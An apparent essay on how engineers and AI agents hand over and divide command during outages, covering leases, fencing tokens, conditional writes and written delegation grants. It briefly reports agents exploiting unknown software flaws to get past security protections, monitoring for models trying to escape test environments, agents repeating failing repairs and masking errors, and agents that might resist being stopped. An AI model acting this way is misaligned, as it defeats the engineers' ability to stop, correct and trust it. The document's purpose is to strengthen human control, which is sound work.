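Hochstein describes how an accidental conflict could grow into a major incident. He is responding to Tane's proposal to put agents on call and let them page a person when they get stuck. Hochstein expects some teams to do this and expects it to work in many cases. But the agents will need permission to act without a person, and he predicts that one day they will face a fault they can't handle and make it worse by trying to repair it. People will join only after several failed repairs, either because an agent pages them or because they notice that something is very wrong.

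The responders then have to understand both the original fault, which was too hard for the agents, and the effects of the failed repairs. The agents may still be acting at this point, and Hochstein can imagine people "fighting the agents" as the agents try one failing repair after another.

Suppose that during a payment outage, an AI agent wrongly detects a surge in customers and adds ten servers. The extra servers send more requests to a card network that is already refusing them, so more payments fail, and the agent adds ten more. An engineer joins, suspects the new servers and removes all 20. Within a minute, the agent detects a shortage and puts them back. Unaware of this, the engineer sees that payments are still failing and concludes that the number of servers makes no difference.

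That conclusion is wrong, but the engineer can't easily tell. People investigate an outage largely by changing one thing and watching the result, which works only if nothing else changes in the meantime. An agent that reacts to each of the engineer's changes invalidates each test, even if every reaction would be a sensible repair by itself.

Failed repairs can also hide the original fault. Darin Pope, the host of DevOps Paradox, mentions an agent that gets past a missing value in a program by adding a check for it. This removes the error message, which may have been the best clue for a responder who joins later.

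Hochstein expects such an incident to be unusually hard, for two reasons. The first is that controlling a system with many possible states requires a complex controller, which is itself difficult to predict. The second is that agents fail in unfamiliar ways. He cites an OpenAI conference talk about agents that used previously unknown software flaws to get past internal security protections and finish their task. He writes that a colleague who did that would seem unreasonable, and he expects more advanced models to be even harder to predict.

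The second reason is less convincing for ordinary outages. Agents on call mostly restart services, roll back releases and change settings, all of which engineers understand. In the example above, anyone who knows that the agent is still running and what assumptions it's acting on can easily predict its behaviour. The danger comes mainly from the engineer not knowing those two things, so a good briefing and a reliable way to stop the agent would remove much of it. Neither would help much with an agent that works around attempts to stop it.

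No public account of an incident matching Hochstein's scenario had appeared by early December 2026. This is only weak evidence that such incidents aren't happening, because companies don't publish reviews of most of their outages and few published systems have write access. The failed repairs in SRE-Marathon resemble the first half of the scenario, but those tests included no people whose actions could conflict with the agents'.

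The outages that hit American banks and the National Security Agency in November 2026 may not be an example of unclear command, though they can sound like one. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked them to botched software patches. AI models had found security flaws, and staff were hurrying to fix them before attackers could use them. Bank of America alone had reportedly assigned 1,000 contractors and 3,000 of its own staff to the work.

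After the models found the flaws, the problem seems to have been that people had too many changes to make and too little time to test them. No report suggests that responders had to struggle with an agent that kept changing things. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the other systems it affects. If that's right, people were formally in command but didn't know enough to use their authority well.

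A later part of the Amazon outage is a closer match, though it also involved no AI agent. Amazon's load balancers share traffic among servers, and a separate system checks the balancers' health and removes any that fail. On the morning of 20 October, this system was checking new servers before their network connections were ready. As a result, healthy equipment failed a check, went out of service, passed the next check and came back. The extra work slowed the checking system until it triggered an automatic failover, which took more working capacity away from customers.

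According to AWS, its monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., and engineers switched off the automatic failover at 9:36. The capacity then came back and the errors stopped. The engineers had been dealing with both the original fault and a repair system that was making the outage worse. They stopped that system 2 hours and 44 minutes after detection, even though Amazon had built it and it had an off switch.

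### When parallel work is safe

A team that tried to solve these problems by requiring the incident commander to approve every action would slow its response a great deal. Suppose five agents each propose an action every five minutes, and the commander needs two minutes to consider each proposal. After half an hour, the agents have made 30 proposals, and 15 are still waiting. Some of those would have helped customers, but the situation may have changed by the time the commander reaches them.

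Most of an agent's work needs no such approval. Nearly all of the Kiro agent's tool calls are queries, which Somarouthu describes as safe to run in parallel, and a team can put controls on the rest. Nawaz Dhandala described a similar arrangement to DevOps Paradox, in which the agent investigates and writes a fix while the engineer sleeps, then pages the engineer to approve it. Any number of agents could investigate this way without conflict, as long as all their changes need the same person's approval.

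Even reading data can do harm, since a hundred agents that query a struggling database at the same time can crash it. Parallel investigation can also waste effort, as Zara's colleagues at Google found when they spent the first two hours of an outage looking into it separately.

Changes are harder to judge. A useful test is whether two actions would be safe in either order and at the same time. Pausing a marketing email and restarting a payment server pass this test. As the example with ten servers showed, restarting two pairs of servers may fail it, even though restarting either pair alone is safe.

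A single commander doesn't have to approve each step, either. Google recommends giving people full autonomy within their assigned roles, and argues that clear roles leave them freer to act because they don't have to second-guess their colleagues. If the commander in the example made each agent responsible for one service, and four out of five proposals affected only the proposing agent's service, the commander would have to review just one proposal every five minutes and could easily keep up.

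Warnings should need no approval. In the last 48 seconds before the Überlingen collision, a controller in Karlsruhe, Germany, could see the danger on his screen. He tried to phone Zurich three times, but maintenance work had disabled the phone system. He could have broadcast a general warning on the emergency frequency, but, as the FAA explains, regulations required controllers to coordinate with the responsible colleague before acting outside their own area. The rule was meant to prevent conflicting instructions, and a third voice might have added to the confusion. But it also stopped a person who knew about the danger from alerting anyone who could act. An agent that isn't in command should always be able to report that another party's action is making things worse.

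Emergency stops are a similar exception. Making the supervisor on the Deepwater Horizon wait for two commanders to agree would have been a mistake. A team can avoid such delays by deciding in advance which protective steps anyone may take without asking. Whoever takes one should announce it immediately. On the rig, the captain was still asking for permission to disconnect about five minutes after the supervisor had pressed the button.

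## Making sure that only one party can act

A team can settle who is in command and still have two parties making changes. The agent may not have learned of the transfer, or a command it sent just before the transfer may take effect just afterward, like the outdated plan in Amazon's October 2025 outage. Pilots reduce this risk with a short spoken exchange, and software engineers have methods that work even when that exchange fails.

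### Three sentences in the cockpit

In a training aircraft, the instructor and the student can both fly the plane, and they hand the controls back and forth during a lesson. The FAA's *Positive Exchange of Flight Controls Program* (1995) attributes many accidents to pilots who misunderstood which of them had control. It recommends an exchange of three sentences. An instructor who wants the student to fly says, "You have the flight controls." The student immediately answers, "I have the flight controls." The instructor then repeats, "You have the flight controls."

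Each sentence prevents a different mistake. When the instructor offers control, the student doesn't have to guess from a gesture or a silence that it's their turn. When the student answers, the instructor knows that somebody has taken over and doesn't let go of an aircraft that nobody is flying. When the instructor repeats the offer, the student knows that the instructor heard the answer, so they don't both keep steering. Google's question to a new incident commander makes the offer and asks for an answer, but it isn't followed by a repetition.

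The FAA also recommends visually checking that the other person has the controls, since people can say the words out of habit. When handing back control, the student keeps flying until the instructor says, "I have the flight controls." Both may hold the controls for a moment, which is evidently better than having no one at the controls.

In an emergency, the instructor takes the controls without waiting for the student to offer them, and calmly announces it. The student has to let go, because anxious students can be "incredibly strong" and the instructor might otherwise have to fight them for the aircraft. The FAA's *Aviation Instructor's Handbook* still recommends the exchange, which the agency calls proven without giving figures.

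SPHAIR's *Change of Controls*, a lesson for trainee pilots in Switzerland, adds that handing over the controls doesn't hand over command. The pilot in command can let somebody else fly and take the controls back at any time. An engineer who takes command of an incident and leaves the agent to make the changes is in the same position, so the engineer and the agent should say whether they are transferring command or the controls.

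For an AI agent, the third sentence is the most useful addition to Google's version. After the engineer says yes, the agent can reply, "You are the incident commander. I have stopped making changes, and one restart is still running." The engineer can then check the record of who holds write access, much as a pilot looks at the other pilot's hands.

### Why no number of replies is enough

The exchange works well in a cockpit because both pilots hear the same words at the same moment, and each can tell that the other has heard them. An agent and an engineer usually send each other messages, and a message can get lost without the sender knowing.

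Computer scientists illustrate the difficulty with the two generals problem, which *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* calls "coordinated attack". Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hills with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals can communicate only by a messenger, who normally takes an hour to cross but might get lost or captured. Even if he gets through every time that night, the generals can't agree to attack.

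Suppose General A sends General B the message "Let's attack at dawn". A won't attack without knowing that the message arrived, so B sends an acknowledgement. But B knows that A is waiting for it, so B won't attack without knowing that it arrived, and A has to acknowledge it in turn.

To prove that this never ends, imagine that some exchange of messages does guarantee a joint attack, and take the shortest one that works. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. The other general must therefore attack whether or not it arrives, or the sender might attack alone. So the last message makes no difference, and the generals could leave it out. That gives a shorter exchange that works, which contradicts the assumption. (An exchange of no messages can't work, because B would never hear of the plan.)

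The proof rules out certainty, but a team can still make failure very unlikely. If one message in a hundred goes missing at random, sending a confirmation three times leaves a one-in-a-million chance of losing every copy. In an outage, though, messages don't go missing at random, because the network carrying them may have failed.

A handoff also requires less coordination than the generals need, because the engineer doesn't have to start at the exact moment the agent stops. The team can choose whether to risk a gap, when nobody acts, or an overlap, when both do.

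| When the agent stops | When the engineer starts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| When it offers command | When the offer arrives | The offer goes missing, and nobody acts |
| When the engineer's "yes" arrives | When they say "yes" | The "yes" goes missing, and both act |
| When the "yes" arrives, which it then confirms | When the confirmation arrives | The confirmation goes missing, and nobody acts |

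If the team added a fourth message and the agent kept acting until the engineer acknowledged the confirmation, the overlap would return. Gaps lead to dropped actions and overlaps lead to duplicated ones, so adding replies only changes which of these the team risks.

The arrangement in the bottom row seems best for most computing incidents. An engineer who hears nothing for ten seconds can end the gap by asking again, but 60,000 duplicate refunds are hard to reverse. Pilots make the opposite choice because an aircraft can't safely go ten seconds without a pilot.

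### Why an instruction to stop isn't enough

Even a stop instruction that reaches an agent may not halt all of its work. An agent waiting for a long command to finish might not read the instruction until afterwards. It may also have queued other commands or started other agents that never receive the instruction. In a long session, the instruction could also drop out of the model's context window.

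An agent also might not comply with every limit. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that monitors for attempts by models to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Whatever stops an agent should therefore be outside it. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews 185 sources on agents that run networks and computer services. It recommends that each level of authority come with gates the agent can't bypass, such as policy checks and approvals. It also points out that an "agent card", a document listing an agent's duties and limits, doesn't enforce any of them. Writing them into the agent's instructions doesn't enforce them either.

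### Leases: authority that runs out

A lease stops an agent by default, because it expires. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, define it as a contract that gives its holder certain rights for a fixed time. They designed leases for computers that keep their own copies of files from a shared server. A computer might hold a lease on a file for ten seconds, during which nobody can change the file without that computer's approval. If the computer crashes or loses its connection, the server doesn't need to reach it, and can allow the change once the lease expires.

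An agent could hold its write access in the same way. Suppose a coordinator, a small program that records who is in command, grants the agent authority for 60 seconds at a time, and the agent asks to renew it every 20 seconds. If the connection breaks, the agent has to stop making changes when its 60 seconds run out, so an engineer who wants command waits at most a minute.

A shorter lease means less waiting after a failure but more renewals. Gray and Cheriton found that ten-second leases on their own file system cut the traffic needed to keep copies consistent by 90% compared with checking every time. The server's total traffic was then only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired, so longer leases could have reduced it only slightly more. Those figures come from file sharing on 1980s workstations and aren't a guide to how long an agent's lease should be. But renewing one agent's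 lease takes almost no effort, so a team can probably use a short one.

The party whose lease is running out should stop acting a little early. If the coordinator's clock runs fast or the agent's runs slow, the coordinator may give command to somebody else a few seconds before the lease ends by the agent's clock. The agent should also count the lease from when it asked for the renewal, not from when the answer arrived.

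*The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes how Google's programs handle a lost connection to Chubby, a service that lets many programs agree which of them is in charge of something. A program that can't renew its lease treats its session as "in jeopardy". It holds back its requests for up to 45 seconds while it tries to reconnect, then either carries on or ends the session. An AI agent in jeopardy could similarly keep reading logs but make no changes.

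A team also has to decide what renews the lease. A language model may take a minute to produce its next step, so an ordinary program would have to renew the lease for it. But that program could keep renewing the lease while the model repeats a failing repair. The coordinator should refuse to renew after a set number of failed repairs, or once a person has taken command.

### Fencing tokens: refusing late commands

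A lease fails if its holder doesn't notice that it has expired. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) gives the example of a program that freezes while it holds a lease. Some programs stop, occasionally for minutes, to clear unused memory. The lease expires during the pause and another program takes over. The first program then resumes and completes its change, even though it no longer holds the lease.

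Checking the lease immediately before each change doesn't solve this, because the program can freeze between the check and the change. Even if the program doesn't freeze, the command can arrive late. Kleppmann cites a GitHub incident in which the network delayed messages for about 90 seconds. He adds that HBase, a widely used database, once had this bug.

Kleppmann's solution is a fencing token, a number that goes up each time authority changes hands. Every command includes its sender's token. The system that receives the commands records the highest token it has seen and rejects any command with a lower one. In his example, the first program has token 33 and freezes. The second gets token 34 and writes to the file. When the first program's write arrives with token 33, the storage system rejects it.

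In the payment outage, the agent might hold token 7 and be restarting the last of the servers when the engineer takes command.

| Time | Event | Highest token the deployment tool has seen |
|---|---|---|
| 02:49:00 | The agent sends a command to restart servers 10, 11 and 12. The command waits in a slow queue. | 7 |
| 02:49:30 | The engineer takes command. The coordinator issues token 8 and notifies the deployment tool. | 8 |
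| 02:50:10 | The engineer finds that only servers 10, 11 and 12 are processing payments correctly, and sends all customers to them. | 8 |
| 02:50:40 | The restart arrives with token 7. The deployment tool refuses it. | 8 |

Without the token, the restart would have cut off every customer trying to pay. The agent did nothing wrong, since it was in command when it sent the restart and couldn't have known what the engineer would do a minute later.

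Without the notification at 02:49:30, the deployment tool would not receive token 8 until the engineer's first command, and it would accept a late restart that arrived before then. That restart would change the system while the engineer was trying to understand it, perhaps while they were still reading the briefing. A server can check a token by asking Chubby whether it is still valid or by comparing it with the newest token the server has received, and Burrows describes both options. Asking is safer, but it makes each change depend on the coordinator being available.

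Fencing also avoids the two generals problem in practice. No exchange of messages can guarantee that notice of the handover will reach the agent, but the handover doesn't require the agent's agreement because the tools reject its commands anyway. An engineer can therefore take over from an agent that has frozen or doesn't answer.

This makes the coordinator essential, so it shouldn't depend on the service that is failing. Chubby normally runs on five machines and keeps working as long as any three are up. When the machine in charge fails, the others elect a replacement. Burrows mentions two elections that took four and six seconds and others that took up to 30, which is short enough for an engineer to wait. The team still needs an emergency route for when the coordinator is down, and should record each use of it.

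### When a system doesn't check

A fence works only where the receiving system checks the token. Suppose that at 02:49 the agent also sent a database restart command to an old maintenance script that doesn't check tokens. At 02:50:40, the deployment tool rejects the server restart, but the database restarts anyway and payments stop. The engineer had good reason to think the agent could no longer change anything, so will probably look for the cause elsewhere.

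Adding the check to a company's own tools can be easy. Burrows describes a case that needed one additional number in each request and two extra statements, one to acquire the lock and one for the server to reject outdated requests. Adding it to another company's product is harder. A team can put its own gateway in front of the product, keep the product's password there, and have the gateway check tokens. A command could still get stuck after passing the gateway, but the gateway would at least stop new commands with outdated tokens.

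For servers that can't check, Chubby offers a waiting period. If the holder of a lock crashes or becomes unreachable, nobody else can claim the lock for up to a minute, which gives late commands time to arrive. Burrows calls this imperfect, and the 90-second delay at GitHub would have outlasted it. An engineer could do the same by hand, waiting a minute or two before changing the database. Whether that's worthwhile depends on how much damage the outage does in the meantime.

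Physical actions are even harder to restrict to one party. The controller of a motorised valve can check a token before the valve starts to move, but it can't stop a person from turning the wheel by hand. A higher token also can't bring back gas that has escaped or a drug that a nurse has given. A student pilot's grip on the flight controls carries no token, so the instructor has to make the student let go. With machinery, the new commander needs somebody to confirm that the previous party has stopped and that nothing is still moving.

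### Conditional writes and Kiro's shared tracker

A fencing token shows whether the sender is in command, but not whether the sender's information is up to date. An engineer with a valid token can still overwrite a change that they haven't noticed. A conditional write prevents this by taking effect only if its target is still in the state that the sender last saw. In Chubby, each file has a number that increases whenever somebody changes the file. A program can send the number it last read along with its own change, and Chubby makes the change only if that number is still current.

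Suppose the payment service has 12 servers and its settings are at version 41. The agent and the engineer both read this, and each decides to add four. The agent's request, "change to 16 if the version is still 41", succeeds and raises the version to 42. The engineer's identical request then fails. The engineer looks again, sees 16 servers and can decide whether that's enough. Without the condition, two requests to "add four" would have produced 20 servers.

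Kiro's team uses a conditional write to prevent duplicate escalations. Several of its agents can notice the same incident at once, and each might reasonably file a ticket with the team whose system is at fault. According to Somarouthu, ten agents working in parallel file only one ticket because they share a tracker. Such a tracker can work by letting an agent add an entry only if the incident doesn't already have one. The first agent adds an entry and files the ticket, and the other nine find that entry and don't file.

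This simple solution prevents a common kind of duplicated action without requiring the agents to talk to each other. A team that copies it should plan for two failures. An agent might add its entry and crash before filing the ticket, in which case the other nine would wrongly assume that somebody had dealt with the incident. Giving the entry a lease solves this by letting another agent take over if no ticket number appears within, say, two minutes. The agents also need to recognise when they are looking at the same incident, because the tracker will accept both entries if one agent calls it "stalled answers" and another "low availability".

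### Actions that are safe to repeat

Some duplicated actions do no harm, so the team needn't work as hard to prevent them. Kleppmann distinguishes locks that save effort from locks that protect correctness. A customer might get the same email twice if an effort-saving lock fails. Only locks that protect correctness justify using all the tokens and checks, because their failure could lead to lost data or a patient receiving the wrong dose of a drug.

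A team can also rewrite its actions so that repeating them is harmless. "Set the number of servers to 16" has the same result however many times it runs, while "add four servers" doesn't. A refund can include a reference number, so that the payment company ignores a second request with the same number. This is especially useful with outside companies, which won't check a team's fencing tokens. A restart can include a condition, such as "restart server 10 if it has been running since before 02:49".

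A command that is safe to repeat can still be unsafe to run late. If the engineer has since raised the number of servers to 20, a delayed copy of "set the number to 16" removes four of them. The command still needs a token or a version number.

### Withdrawing credentials

The bluntest method is to withdraw the agent's credentials for making changes. This works even with systems that don't check tokens, as long as they check passwords. It also stops an agent that ignores instructions, provided it hasn't obtained other credentials.

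Withdrawing access may not take effect immediately, because some systems store a user's permission for several minutes. Credentials that expire after five minutes limit this delay, and work much like a lease. Withdrawing access also doesn't cancel a command that a system has already accepted. The late restart at 02:50:40 would have gone ahead if the deployment tool had checked the agent's password at 02:49.

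The team should give each agent its own credentials. If an agent shares an account with the nightly backup, for example, withdrawing its access also stops the backup, and an engineer who knows this may hesitate. The agent should keep its read access so that it can answer questions and continue investigating. The team should withdraw its write access when the engineer agrees to take over, not when the engineer logs in.

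### Actions in progress

All these methods control what an agent can start, but the new commander also has to deal with actions the agent hasn't finished. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 AI agent systems and identified two kinds of human control. Interruption controls let a person pause or stop the agent, while takeover controls also let the person do the work directly. They argue that the value of both depends partly on what happens to an action already under way, which might abort, finish its current step or roll back. They raise this as a question for designers and don't recommend an answer.

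Pausing an agent can leave nobody handling an outage, because an engineer who presses "pause" to read the logs may not think they have taken over. The pause button should therefore prompt the engineer to specify who is now in command, or return control to the agent after a few minutes unless the engineer objects.

Databases use transactions to avoid leaving work half-finished. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) describes a transaction as a change that happens completely or not at all. If somebody interrupts a transfer between two accounts, neither balance changes. An agent should use transactions wherever a system offers them. But many repairs involve several systems, and each step affects customers immediately, so somebody has to decide what to do with a half-finished repair.

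A reasonable rule has three parts:

1. If the action can stop at a point that leaves the system working, stop it at the next such point.
2. If it can't, and finishing would do no harm, let it finish.
3. If finishing would do harm, roll it back, provided the team has tested how.

| Action in progress | What to do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting 12 servers in groups of three | Finish the current group, then stop | The service works normally between groups |
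| Emailing 60,000 customers about the outage | Stop now | Each email is complete in itself, and the rest may be out of date |
| Converting customer records to a new format | Finish | The software can't read a mixture of formats, and the new one works |
| Installing a faulty release that can't run alongside the old one | Roll back | Finishing would spread the fault, and the team has tested the way back |

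Rolling back is sometimes riskier than finishing. A conversion that has run for 18 minutes and is 90% complete needs two more minutes to finish, but might need another 18 to undo. If finishing would do harm and nobody has tested a rollback, the commander has to judge whether finishing or rolling back would be worse. An agent shouldn't start an action like that without a person's approval.

The team can decide in advance where each type of action can safely stop, so that nobody has to work this out during a crisis. The agent can include these stopping points in its briefing.

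Fencing can conflict with this rule. Suppose the agent restarts a group of servers with three commands, which take the servers out of service, restart them and put them back. If the engineer takes command after the restart, the deployment tool refuses the agent's last command because it has token 7. The fence prevents a duplicated action but causes the last command to be dropped, so customers can't reach the servers even though they are healthy.

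The engineer can give the agent a new permission under token 8 that is limited to that group of servers and expires after five minutes. Alternatively, the agent can send all three commands as a single job. The deployment tool checks the token once, at the start, and then either completes the job or undoes it. This is safer if the agent disappears halfway, but changing the token no longer stops a job that has started, so the job needs its own stop button.

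In an emergency, the engineer may have to take over without waiting for a safe stopping point. The coordinator should then list every action that the fence interrupted, because the agent may have frozen and be unable to report them.

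## Dividing authority and returning it to the agent

In a partial handoff, an engineer takes command of an outage and the agent keeps some clearly defined work. If the engineer also had to search the logs, restart servers and check whether payments were recovering, they would have little time left to direct the response.

Mirsky and colleagues point out that authority can vary between gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An engineer who takes command mainly needs to take over choosing the actions. The agent can keep gathering and analysing information, and carry out the repairs the engineer chooses. The engineer can change the agent's share of the work at any time, but the agent can't change the engineer's, so this isn't a unified command.

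### Where to draw the line

A team can divide the work in at least four ways.

| Line | The agent keeps | The engineer keeps | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading or writing | Searching logs and running queries | All changes | The engineer has to make every change, however small |
| Reversible or irreversible | Restarting servers | Refunding customers | Undoing an action may not undo its harm, since a customer whose payment failed may have bought elsewhere |
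| One system or another | The web servers | The payment database | Systems affect each other, so restarted web servers may all reconnect to the database at once |
| Before or after a set time | Write access until 04:00 | Everything afterwards | The plan may stop making sense before 04:00 |

These ways of dividing authority work better together. For example, the instruction "Restart the web servers, one at a time, until 04:00" limits the agent to one system, one reversible action and one period.

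Bilal and colleagues add a useful category between reading and writing. They divide an agent's permitted tools into three sets:

permitted tools = read + propose + execute

Read tools fetch evidence, propose tools draft a plan or a change, and execute tools apply it. An agent with no execute tools can still write a complete repair for the engineer to check and run. Bilal and colleagues want each draft to include the conditions it relies on, the checks it has passed, a plan for trying it on a small part of the system, and the signs that should trigger a rollback.

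For agents that do have execute tools, they propose scoring each change:

risk = α × blast + β × novelty + γ × (1 − coverage)

Blast is how much the change could affect, novelty is how far it differs from changes that have proved safe, and coverage is how thoroughly the team's tests exercise what it alters. The team chooses the weights α, β and γ. The agent may make the change only if it complies with policy, passes verification and scores no higher than a threshold. Changes that score above the threshold are considered high-risk and go to a person.

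Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.3, and the team measures blast as the share of servers affected. All the numbers are invented.

| Change | Blast | Novelty | Coverage | Risk | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart one server | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 | Agent |
| Change how every server looks up card details | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.87 | Engineer |
| Refund 60,000 customers with the usual tool | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | Agent |

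The refund gets the lowest score because it affects no servers, although it's the hardest of the three to reverse. A better measure of blast would help, but the formula also has no term for reversibility. Bilal and colleagues account for it separately by requiring a rollback plan, which the refund wouldn't have.

They present all this as a template that each team has to calibrate. Five of the 13 working systems in their review could draft changes or make limited ones. Nobody had tested any of the five through the whole sequence of proposal, independent check, execution and rollback.

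### Separate agents for reading and writing

*AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates reading from writing by assigning them to different agents. An agent called the Observer plans the investigation but can't run commands. It sends instructions to the Probe, which can only read, or to the Executor, which can make changes. The Executor accepts only commands on an approved list, and it can ask the Probe to check the system's state immediately before it acts. A fourth agent condenses the results for the Observer, which never receives the raw output.

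This structure would make a partial handoff easy. An engineer could switch off the Executor, or require approval for each of its commands, while the Observer and the Probe kept investigating. But the design has no such role for a person. The Observer decides when to call the Executor, so one planner directs both the reading and the writing.

On AIOpsLab, a benchmark with 86 tasks in running cloud services, AOI solved 66.3% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, compared with 41.9% for the best earlier system. Yang and colleagues credit the separation of reading from writing. But the two systems also differ in other ways, such as how they store and condense evidence, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the separation contributed. The result does suggest that a team can separate the two without giving up much diagnostic ability. A live outage doesn't allow five fresh attempts.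 With one attempt per task, a smaller model that the researchers trained for the job solved 42.9% of 63 tasks it hadn't trained on.

### Keeping only the decision to release

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a person who gave agents almost all the work but decided herself what took effect. She had no formal training in software engineering, but used coding agents to build a platform that handles scheduling, payroll and other work for a healthcare practice. She couldn't have built it alone or checked the code line by line.

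One agent wrote the code, and a second reviewed it without having seen the first one's conversation. The operator tried each change on a private copy of the platform, and nothing reached production without her approval. She also decided which lessons the agents would carry into later sessions. The agents had no access to production data.

A responder who can't follow every step of an agent's repair could similarly control when the repair reaches customers. But the operator could judge for herself only what she could see, such as a booking page she could try out. She relied on automatic checks for backups and audits, and several of them misled her. Some backup monitors confirmed that backup steps had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result, so a check that never ran couldn't lower the score.

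In the most serious failure, a monitor misclassified legitimate long-running work as a fault and repeatedly attempted an automatic repair, which disrupted the platform. The operator had kept control over releases, but the monitor could still change the running system. A team that divides authority between an engineer and an agent should therefore also list every monitor and script that can act by itself.

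This is a single case, based on two interviews and six months of project records. The operator helped create the system and the rules for supervising it, which may have made the account too favourable. Ferris and Bonilla didn't compare her approach with another, so they can't say whether it reduced defects. The agents that wrote and reviewed the code came from the same model family and may have missed the same problems. The operator could usually take her time over a release, unlike an engineer handling an outage.

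### What sharing control costs

Dividing the work also means having to coordinate it. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) measures how much harder this makes the task, using simulated calls to a phone company's technical support. The agent can look up and change the customer's account. The customer, played by another language model, has 30 tools for checking and changing the phone. In a typical problem, mobile data has stopped working because the phone is in airplane mode and the account doesn't allow roaming. The agent can fix the account but has to talk the customer through fixing the phone.

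The researchers also ran the same 114 tasks with the agent controlling both sets of tools. Moving from solo to shared control lowered the success rate by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1, to 34%, and by 25 points for another OpenAI model, o4-mini. Some of this drop came from mistakes by the simulated customer, which prevented success in three of the 50 conversations that people checked.

Newer models have nearly eliminated the problem on this benchmark. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives a score of 98.0% under shared control, so sharing can't have cost that model more than about two points. (The benchmark's maker, Sierra, has also corrected some of the tasks, so old and new scores may not be strictly comparable.)

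Sharing the work is harder in an outage than on a support call. In τ²-bench, only one party acts at a time and their tools don't overlap, so the agent and the customer can't restart the same server at once. The customer also mostly follows the agent's instructions, while an engineer in command of an outage would be giving the instructions. The high score is good evidence that current models can guide a cooperative person through a repair, but weak evidence that they can work safely alongside someone who is making their own changes.

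Older coding agents had more trouble when they shared work with each other. In *CooperBench* (2026), two agents that each built one feature did worse than one agent building both, by as much as 50% for leading models such as GPT-5. *The Specification Gap* (2026) found that two agents splitting a piece of code scored 25 to 39 percentage points lower than one agent, and that even the most detailed specification didn't remove the gap. These results may not apply to an agent working with an engineer, but it seems sensible to give the agent a whole task, such as restarting the web servers, instead of half of one.

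### What the agent needs before it resumes

Eventually the engineer may want to return command to the agent, often to sleep. By then the agent's information about the system is out of date, and its earlier plan may be harmful.

The agent should start by reading the system's current state, including software versions, settings, running jobs and silenced alarms. It shouldn't continue from its own notes. If the team uses fencing tokens, the agent needs a new one.

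The agent also needs a list of what the engineer changed. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das et al., 2026) describes a four-step cycle for tasks in which a person does part of the work. The agent gives an instruction, the person acts and confirms, and the agent checks the result by comparing the system's state before and after. The same comparison would help here, because an engineer working at four in the morning will probably forget to mention something. The agent can list every difference since it lost command and ask about any the engineer hasn't explained.

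The explanations matter because a deliberate change can look like a fault. In the payment outage, the engineer sent all customers to servers 10, 11 and 12. An agent that sees three busy servers and nine idle ones would spread the customers out again, unless it knows that those nine weren't processing payments correctly. The agent can find the change in a log, but it can get the reason only from the engineer. It should then read the reasons back to the engineer.

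Normal metrics aren't enough reason to return command to the agent. If the engineer took over because the agent's repairs kept failing, the agent shouldn't get permission to try the same repairs until somebody understands why they failed.

### Written delegation in emergency management

Emergency managers have a document for granting authority with limits. FEMA's training course *Basic Incident Command System for Initial Response* says that an elected official or agency head may need to delegate authority to an incident commander, for example when the incident is outside the commander's jurisdiction. The delegation can be verbal but is ideally written. It should cover legal and financial limits, reporting, priorities and communication with the public, and specify the conditions the commander must achieve before transferring command or leaving.

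FEMA's one-page sample form for delegating authority names the commander, the incident, the person the commander answers to, and that person's alternate. It has space for specific directions and the time the authority takes effect, and both parties sign it. The official who delegates the authority keeps ultimate responsibility for the incident.

Most of this would suit an agent, including the named stand-in, who could respond if the engineer doesn't wake up. But the form gives the commander "full authority" within the agency's policy and then lists restrictions. An agent's grant should instead list what the agent may do and exclude everything else, because nobody can anticipate every unwise action. FEMA's delegation lasts until the incident ends, a new commander takes over, or somebody removes the commander for just cause. An agent's grant should also expire at a set time, and the engineer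 should be able to cancel it without giving a reason.

FEMA doesn't require a delegation of authority when commanders act within authority they already have, as a fire chief does at a house fire. A team could likewise give its agent standing permission for routine repairs and write a delegation only for unusual work.

### A grant for the payment outage

Suppose that by 04:10 the engineer has postponed the subscription renewals and found that release 418 emptied the card-details store, which is now refilling. Servers 10, 11 and 12 can handle the night's customers but not the morning's. The engineer wants to sleep while the agent brings the other nine servers back into use.

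| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Command | The agent is incident commander from 04:10. The engineer remains responsible. |
| Goal | All 12 servers taking payments before traffic rises at 07:00. |
| State, read at 04:08 | 0.8% of payments are failing. The store of card details is 60% full and filling. |
| Engineer's changes and reasons | Sent all customers to servers 10–12, because the others weren't processing payments correctly. Postponed renewals to 10:00, because the card network was refusing requests. |
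| The agent may | Restart servers 1–9, one at a time. Send each restarted server one-twelfth of customers. Wait ten minutes and compare payments attempted with payments completed before starting the next. |
| The agent may not | Do anything else to the payment system. In particular, it may not install releases, start renewals, issue refunds, silence alarms or pass this authority to another agent. |
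| Ends | When all 12 servers have worked normally for 20 minutes, or at 06:30, whichever comes first. The agent then pages the engineer. |
| Void if | More than 2% of payments fail for two minutes; the store stops filling before it's full; a restarted server fails its check; anybody else changes the payment system; the monitoring data is more than two minutes old; or any responder says stop. |
| If void | The agent stops making changes. A separate program pages the engineer, then the backup engineer after five minutes. If payments are failing, it first sends all customers back to servers 10–12, once only. |

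The agent takes about 12 minutes to restart each server, so it should finish restarting by 06:00 and reach the end condition by 06:20. If it doesn't, the 06:30 limit leaves the engineer half an hour before traffic rises.

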